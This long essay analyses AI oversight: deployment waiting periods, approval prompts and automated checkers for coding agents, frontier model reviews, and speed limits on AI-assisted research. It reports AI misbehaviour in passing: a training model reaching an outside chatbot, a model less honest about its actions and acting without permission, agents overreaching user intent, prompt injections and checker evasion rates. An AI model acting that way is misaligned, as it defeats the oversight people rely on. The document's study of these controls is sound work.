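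Under the emergency exception, the auditor could let a developer use a corrected version early if the current model is already causing damage and the corrected version could stop it. The permission would cover a single checkpoint and a single incident, and a public body would later confirm or cancel it. The formula supports such an exception. If a faulty refund agent is losing $20,000 a day, delaying the repair by a day costs more than the $10,000 of expected loss that a day of testing could remove, so the best wait is zero.

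The narrow limits also make fake security reports less useful. A developer, or a model trying to reduce its restrictions, would gain only one early use for one purpose, and someone else would check the reason afterwards.

Lawmakers would set the length of the wait, and Wang suggests that they may need to increase it as models become more capable. Problems that involve many agents working together, long tasks or a model's memory take longer to appear. The initial wait of 10 days is only slightly longer than the week or so that many outside testers have had before public releases, so the main gain at first would be that testing starts earlier.

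An AI company's chief executive had proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first, because millions of users would try things that no test team would think of. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build the next one.

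The drawback is that the public would run into some of the faults first, like people who install a new package on its first day. That may be acceptable for a model that often gives bad legal advice, because the problem would be found quickly. It is much harder to justify for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because even one such use could be a catastrophe. Patel accepts that developers should build safeguards against such uses before release, which would still require some private testing.

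A retailer can combine both on a small scale. After a week of private testing, it could let the refund agent serve 1 per cent of its customers with a $50 limit, and have someone read every refund. This would keep the possible loss to a small fraction of $5 million, while real customers, including a few dishonest ones, start to expose faults that the testers missed. With so few customers, though, rare faults may take months to appear. Similarly, the AI Futures Project thinks that releasing frontier models only to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of a public release.

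## Review steps and approval prompts

A waiting period ends on schedule even if testers have found a serious fault. A review step adds someone who can act on that finding. If testers report that strangers can trick an AI refund agent into paying out, a reviewer can refuse the agent permission to issue refunds, or allow refunds only to the original card.

How much review helps depends on the share of bad requests the reviewer catches and the share of good requests the reviewer refuses.

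### A thousand requests

Suppose teams at a large company make 1,000 requests a year to expand what their AI agents can do, and 10 of these would cause serious harm. An attentive reviewer catches eight of the 10 but also refuses about 50 of the 990 good requests. A tired reviewer catches two and refuses perhaps 10 good ones.

| | Attentive reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests caught, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
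| Good requests refused, out of 990 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 14% | 17% |
| Share of all requests approved | 94.2% | 98.8% |

Even the attentive reviewer is wrong in about six out of seven refusals, because good requests are much more common than bad ones. Most teams that complain about a refusal will therefore have a fair point, which makes a good review process hard to defend inside a company.

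The approval rate is almost useless for judging the quality of review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of these requests and the tired one approves 98.8 per cent. The company could tell them apart by adding a few requests that it knows are bad and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Whether careful review is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and r the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. Let H be the harm from a bad expansion, D the cost of refusing a good one, and k the cost of the reviewer's time. Then

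value of review per request = pcH − (1 − p)rD − k

Say a bad expansion does $10,000 of harm, a wrong refusal costs $200, and the attentive reviewer spends ten minutes, or $10, on each request. On average, the attentive review prevents $80 of harm per request and costs $10 in wrong refusals and $10 in time, so it is worth $60. The tired reviewer's ten-second review is worth about $18. If a bad expansion does only $1,000 of harm, the attentive review loses the company $12 per request, while the tired one roughly breaks even. A company that reviews every request with the same care will waste money on those that could do little harm, and will probably tire out its reviewers too.

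### Prompts that users approve

An approval prompt makes the user the reviewer, often dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

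A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they evidently read those, and this contrast is more suggestive of carelessness with commands. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons, such as taste or cost, and they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

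An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, so on this measure they did worse than the tired reviewer.

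The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Still, the result would have to be wrong by a very large factor for manual approval to look like a good safeguard.

Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That fits habituation, the loss of attention to something seen repeatedly. But some of the decline could arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

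Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered general-purpose programming languages such as Python, which an agent can use to do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

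Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Part of the increase may be due to selection, since people who dislike giving an agent freedom are less likely to reach their 750th session.

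The same study found that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may be shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This can work well when a program is going in the wrong direction, but it is much weaker protection against a deleted database, because the user has to notice the command before it finishes.

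In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the five asked users for frequent decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

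The label on a setting can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", but with it on, Claude created an email draft without asking. An automated reviewer had apparently approved the action, and Claude didn't tell the user. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably assume that Claude did nothing without their consent.

### Evidence from browser warnings

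In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake login pages, and about a quarter of Chrome's, so they were far more careful than Anthropic's testers.

Warnings about a website's security certificate did worse, at least in Chrome, where users clicked through 70 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent in Firefox. Such warnings are often false alarms, because a harmless site may have let its certificate expire. Firefox remembered a user's exception by default, while Chrome showed the same warning again on the next visit. Repetition may explain part of the gap, though the two browsers' warnings also looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss.

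*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence of habituation. The researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day workweek. Attention to repeated warnings declined, then partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

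That suggests approval prompts could easily be improved by varying their design and giving people a break. Neither change would be much help to a developer who sees 100 prompts in an afternoon.

Habituation may not be the main problem everywhere. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), Reeder and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they saw a real warning. People gave many reasons for going ahead, such as trusting the site, and no single cause dominated. Browser makers had improved their warnings considerably by then.

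The most important difference between browser warnings and agent approval prompts is probably how often they appear. A browser can go weeks without showing a warning, and the warning is often about a real danger, while an agent that asks about every command trains its user to expect to say yes. Users would pay more attention to the refund agent's prompt if it appeared only for refunds above $500 or refunds to a new card.

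### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to ask users for approval less often. An agent can store the user's answer, or run inside a sandbox where it can't damage anything valuable. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to a network.

When a system remembers a user's answer to an approval prompt, one careless click can become permanent. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from users' choices but give them no way to undo that learning. If a support worker hurriedly approves one refund to a new card, the system shouldn't treat that as approval for all such refunds.

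Another approach is to sort actions into risk tiers. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the developer can undo an edit. Other actions, such as running most commands or fetching a web page, go to an automated checker. Sorting saves the most attention when harmless actions are common.

A system that rates each step separately will miss the danger when steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that opens a complaint containing hidden instructions, then follows them and discloses a customer's account details. Opening a complaint and answering a question about an account are both routine, but doing one after the other can be dangerous.

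A human approver may miss it too. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the damage may already have happened before the prompt appears, and that an attacker can lead the agent to the prompt through a series of innocent-looking steps. They want a system that tracks the whole sequence and asks for a person's review only at selected moments, showing them the relevant history. The design is sensible, but they don't test whether seeing this history helps people make better decisions.

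Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance did not get worse during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed.

The checker works in two stages. A quick filter flags any action that might be dangerous, and a slower check then allows the flagged actions that seem harmless. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions to see how many harmless ones it would block, and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

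| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check avoids about 810 wrong refusals for every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about one in ten of all overreaching actions, which the filter alone would have stopped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

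In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to an action, though it usually identified the action as dangerous. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. A user who was paying attention would see the mistake at once, because they would know what they had meant.

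Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also hides the content of files and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions. As a result, the checker sometimes lacks the context it needs. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

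Results from ordinary use also favour the checker, but less decisively. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

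Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the checker is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models each faced 720 such attacks with the checker on, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with all permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. When Apollo Research built attacks to fool the checker, 7 per cent got past it even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

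A company could also use a checker to decide which requests a person reviews. If the quick filter performed equally well on the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, it would flag about nine of the 10 bad ones and 84 of the good ones. The attentive reviewer would then read 93 requests instead of 1,000, and about one in ten would be bad. At the same rates as before, the reviewer would catch seven or eight bad requests and wrongly refuse about four good ones. This would give nearly as much protection as having the reviewer read everything, with less than a tenth of the wrong refusals, provided that the filter and the reviewer don't tend to miss the same bad requests.

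Claude Code similarly stops and asks the user after the checker has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Committees that approve software changes

Many companies require a committee, often called a *change advisory board*, to approve changes to important software. The board may meet weekly and consist mainly of managers from outside the team that wrote the change. It is probably the closest existing model for a company committee that approves new powers for AI agents.

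The best-known research on review steps for software changes comes from DORA, a research programme on software teams that is now part of Google. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report on four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents rated statements about how their team worked, including how it approved changes. They also estimated how often the team released software, how long a change took to go live, what share of changes caused failures, and how quickly the team recovered from them.

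Forsgren and colleagues found that teams that needed approval from an outside board or manager were slower on all three measures of speed, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams that relied on review by a colleague, or had no approval process, performed better overall. The researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process.

DORA's 2019 report similarly found that organisations with a heavy approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that such a process was associated with fewer failures.

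Part of this finding is close to true by definition, because DORA's performance rating includes the time a change takes to go live, and waiting a week for a meeting adds to that time. The failure rate is the important result, because a board's review is supposed to justify the delay by making changes safer.

But a survey can't show what would happen to the same company without its board. A bank with old, fragile software is more likely to set up a board than a young company with good automated tests. In an invented example, 20 per cent of changes at fragile companies fail without a board, and 15 per cent fail with one. At sturdy companies, 15 per cent fail without a board. If only the fragile companies have boards, a survey will find a 15 per cent failure rate in both groups, and boards will seem to have no effect even though each one prevents a quarter of its company's failures.

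DORA also relied on volunteers, whom it reached largely through mailing lists and social media, and the same person usually described both the approval process and the results. A failure rate counts a five-minute fault the same as a week-long outage, so it could miss the benefit of a board that does nothing about common small failures but stops a rare disaster.

Review boards may achieve little because a manager with five minutes to assess a change in unfamiliar code can't see most of its faults. Delay may also lead teams to save up changes and release them together, as they do after a release freeze. Forsgren et al. recommend review by a colleague who knows the code, along with automated tests that can block a faulty change.

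For the refund agent, the colleague could be an engineer who understands payments and didn't build the agent. The engineer is more likely than a committee to notice that one complaint can produce two refunds. But a committee may be better able to consider whether the retailer should let an agent handle refunds at all. DORA's data provide little evidence on that question, because most software changes don't give a program a new kind of power.

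### Reviews of whole models

A fault in a frontier model can affect millions of people, so a careful review is easier to justify. Outsiders know far more about some of the three reviews below than about others.

| | Who can refuse | Known evidence | Refusal or change on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged review | Company leadership | Company tests, monitoring of staff use, some outside tests | One release cancelled and stronger safeguards for another model, both before the current process was published |
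| US access before release | Nobody under the order itself, though officials have used other powers | Not public | One limited release and one temporary withdrawal |
| China's filing | The internet regulator | Developer's safety assessment and test results | No public list of refusals |

In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for its models. Researchers first use a model in a sealed-off environment, then staff use it in their ordinary work, and finally the company releases it (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

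When OpenAI lets its staff use a model, the model's reach expands greatly, because it can then access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits, and replays old coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and re-examines the warnings from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

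Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees that decision. The people who can refuse a release therefore work for the company that would profit from it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write a structured safety argument before they continue a frontier training run. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

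Giving several managers a veto raises both the share of bad runs caught and the share of good runs wrongly refused. If three managers each catch half of the bad runs and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 87.5 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly refuse about 14 per cent of the good ones. In practice all three will read the same document, so if its writers left out a problem, the third manager is hardly more likely to notice it than the first.

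Under the proposal, a training run should also pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time. This is much safer than letting a model go ahead when a reviewer misses a deadline, but it wouldn't always be enough. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

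In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before the planned launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

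That decision is costly for a company, so it is fairly good evidence that the review was real. It stopped only that model, since OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Earlier that month, OpenAI had changed a release after a review instead of stopping it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company judged Astra to be its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, and that the model therefore required stronger safeguards.

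The American government's role is less clear. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so officials formally can't block a release after examining a model. But they have other powers. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

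Voluntary access may give officials more influence than the order suggests, because a developer knows what could follow if it ignores their concerns. But outsiders can't judge the quality of the review. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

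In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator can withhold approval, and the company can't lawfully launch the service without it.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. Most of the tests concern what a model writes, including political content that the government forbids, so they would reveal little about whether an agent exceeds its permissions.

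The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. It publishes the services that pass, but not how many it rejected or made companies change, so the total doesn't show how strict the review is.

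## Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A two-week wait before an AI model can help build its successor may delay later models by more than two weeks. Each model speeds up work on the next, so the delays add up over generations. By contrast, a two-week wait before a retailer's agent can issue refunds delays those refunds by only two weeks.

Delay also matters more here than it does for a faulty refund agent. If AI research is speeding up faster than people can test the results, a few extra months may be valuable, provided someone uses them to make later models safer.

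In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a range of activities. At one end, models write code to filter training data, as they have done at AI companies for years. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a future model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He says that no model can do this yet, that one may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

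Anthropic's research already relies heavily on AI. In November 2026 METR published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

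### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

Amodei wants a federal law that would require AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The law would also slow development when safety falls behind, and use a waiting period to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

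*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait without a law requiring it. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says it may grow longer. The rule is also narrower than Wang's proposal, which would allow only safety testing during the wait, because it doesn't stop staff from using the new model for work unrelated to AI research.

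On the same day, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the *pretraining* of Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. This one-time delay is separate from the 14-day wait, which applies to every finished frontier model and lets training continue. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports.

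### Four generations with and without a wait

Suppose each new model would take researchers 12 months to develop without AI, and each model doubles the speed of research once researchers can use it. If they can use each model as soon as it is finished, the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1.5, for a total of 22.5 months.

If each new model has to wait two months before it helps with research, researchers carry on during that time with whatever they had before. After finishing the first model, they work for two more months without AI help and complete two of the 12 months of research that the second model needs. The other ten take five months at double speed, so the second model takes seven months instead of six. The third takes four months instead of three, and the fourth takes 2.5 instead of 1.5. The total rises to 25.5 months.

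Each two-month wait costs only one month because research continues at half the speed it could have had. More generally, let W be the amount of research a model needs and w the length of the wait. Let s_old and s_new be the speeds of research with the previous model and the new one. Without a wait, the next model takes W/s_new. With a wait, it takes w + (W − s_old × w)/s_new. The difference is

delay per generation = w × (1 − s_old/s_new)

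If research stopped during the wait, s_old would be zero and the developer would lose the full two months. If the new model made research only 10 per cent faster than its predecessor, a 14-day wait would set the developer back by little more than a day. Anthropic's wait may set it back by about that much today. METR's twofold speed-up is relative to work without AI, but the formula depends on how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the last one.

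The formula works only while each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. In this example, it fails at the fifth generation. Researchers finish the fifth model in 1.5 months with the help of the third, before they are allowed to use the fourth. When they start on the sixth, they still can't use the fourth or fifth.

| Wait | Fourth model finished | Delay | Eighth model finished | Delay |
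|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 22.5 | – | Month 23.9 | – |
| Half a month | Month 23.3 | 0.8 months | Month 25.5 | 1.6 months |
| 2 months | Month 25.5 | 3 months | Month 29.3 | 5.3 months |
| 3 months | Month 27 | 4.5 months | Month 31.5 | 7.6 months |
| 9 months | Month 33 | 10.5 months | Month 41.3 | 17.3 months |

The comparison with a control rod fits this example well. The two-month wait lengthens the second generation by only a sixth, but it makes the eighth take about five times as long. Without a wait, an infinite number of generations would fit into 24 months, which is absurd. The wait prevents this because researchers in any two-month period can use only models that existed when it began.

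The example assumes that research never gets harder. If each model needed twice as much research as the last, the doubling in speed would only offset the extra work, and every generation would take 12 months. The wait would still add a month to each, but there would be no acceleration to control. Real training runs also need chips and time, which extra research help can't replace.

### What the published forecasts say

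The AI Futures Project has built a much more detailed forecasting model of how AI could speed up its own development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the project used the model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal. Gould and Bostock used its latest version to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

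| Milestone | Source | Delay from a longer wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | Lifland | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 126 days (60 days) | 37 days |

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would let developers use small improvements in research immediately, so it would probably cause less delay. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All his estimates are medians from wide ranges.

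The two sets of results look different mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. Full automation of AI research is delayed by about the length of the wait. Superintelligence comes last, after more waits have added up, so it is delayed by 2.1 times the length of a 60-day wait and 2.6 times the length of a 14-day one.

The simple calculation shows the same pattern. A two-month wait delays the eighth model by 2.7 times the length of the wait, while a half-month wait delays it by 3.2 times. The shorter wait causes more delay per day of waiting because more generations take longer than the wait, and each of those adds the full wait to the delay.

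That agreement is reassuring about the logic, but it isn't independent evidence, because Lifland and Gould and Bostock rely on forecasting models from the same group. Nobody has yet seen AI research accelerate as much as they describe. If that group is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets of estimates will be wrong too.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The formula expresses this gap as the ratio s_old/s_new. Frequent small improvements keep the ratio close to 1, so each wait adds little delay, though there are more waits.

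Lifland also estimated that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during those six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better methods. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) nevertheless quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a company can lose a lot of business in six weeks even if the delay has little effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

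### A nine-month lag or a limit on computing power

In the simple calculation, the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggested delays the fourth model by 10.5 months and the eighth by more than 17. Researchers would work with tools several generations old while the company had much better ones on its own computers. The lag would gain far more time than Amodei's proposal, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to cheat.

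Another option is a cap on the computing power, or *compute*, that a company may use for AI research. A cap slows even research done without AI help, while a waiting period removes only the extra speed that the newest model provides. If research speed were proportional to compute, halving the compute would double the time needed for the four models, from 22.5 months to 45. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. If speed rose with the square root of compute, the four models would take about 32 months, which would still delay them more than a two- or three-month wait would.

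Which rule works better depends on what drives progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. A length that had been doubling every six months would then double every year.

That result assumes that better methods come from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on compute. This assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster on the same chips. If the assumption is right, a wait does little, because the help it withholds isn't the main source of progress. If AI can instead do much of the work with few experiments, which is the situation that worries Amodei, a wait is more useful and a cap is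 less useful.

A single cut in compute causes a one-time delay, whereas a limit on compute growth would put a developer further behind every year. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats the capability of a developer's best model as a stock, which the developer adds to at a rate that depends on its computers' performance multiplied by its software's efficiency. Suppose this rate normally grows tenfold each year and the government cuts the developer's computers to a tenth. The developer ends up about a year behind, but its capabilities can then grow as fast as before. The real delay would be longer, because fewer computers would also slow software research.

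Amodei has discussed both limits on research compute and a rule that would block more capable models until their safeguards catch up. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer models. Lifland prefers caps on research compute because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to judge which models are safe without controversy.

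A waiting period avoids most of those judgements too, because an inspector mainly needs to know when training ended and how staff used the model afterwards. But it makes careful and careless developers wait the same 60 days. The agency in Amodei's plan could improve on this by lengthening the wait for developers whose tests were poor, though it would then have to make some of the judgements that Lifland distrusts.

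### Whether a few months are enough

Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plans, thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Häggström deliberately makes this estimate generous by assuming that no progress happens during the waits. If research continued at half speed, as in the simple calculation, the same six waits would add only about 42 days of delay. He also suspects that six generations may be far too many, which would shrink the delay further.

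The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days also falls short of what Amodei says he wants. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with capabilities, and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that a delay of 126 days is well short of that. If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days. The ratio seems to fall as waits get longer, so the wait needed is probably longer than that.

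Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it would give companies practice at this kind of slowdown.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiment. Amodei calls it a "first small step", and he proposes the longer wait alongside testing and powers to block dangerous models, so the wait doesn't have to gain a year or two by itself. Anthropic can also learn whether staff follow the rule, and what the company gives up by following it, before anyone tries to enforce a 90-day wait.

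However, the experiment would have to lead to a longer wait fairly soon. Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes METR's findings as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. He thinks avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. On that view, a year of trying 14-day waits would use up most of the time in which a longer one could help. If progress is slower than he expects, there is more time to experiment, but also less acceleration for a wait to restrain.

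### Rivals and China

A developer that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days but not the 60 to 90 it recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times links that gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström finds this indefensible. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

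The writer Scott Alexander disagrees in *Against SURA* (2026), whose title refers to the idea that companies should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He favours a global pause, but thinks a company that can't get one should prepare for the race to continue. In his view, companies that take safety seriously should then agree to pause together at the last possible moment, for as long as their lead over the others allows. They could then use very advanced AI to help with safety research during the pause, whereas a company that stops early uses up its lead while the available AI is less useful.

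Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause on condition that others follow, and resume training if they don't. During the pause, it could move its researchers to safety and product work. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

Anthropic's wait avoids much of this dispute because it delays research so little. Even if each new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back a week per generation, while a lead is usually measured in months. The wait also lengthens later, faster generations by a larger proportion, so it partly fits Alexander's advice to slow down near the end. But rivals have little reason to respond to so short a delay, which limits what the wait can achieve.

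A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would put American companies on an equal footing with each other, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland estimates a delay of 3.5 to 5 months in automating white-collar work, so the wait could use up from about 30 to more than 80 per cent of that lead. A nine-month lag might use up all of it.

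This comparison is rough because a six-month lead today may not stay at six months once AI research accelerates. Even if it did, the leader could end up much further ahead in capability. A wait would then set the leader back further than its length suggests, but it would also slow the burst of progress that people fear.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. One way is to tighten export controls on advanced chips. If the controls work, they could offset some of the time American companies lose by waiting. If they don't, a wait of several months becomes harder to defend without an agreement with China.

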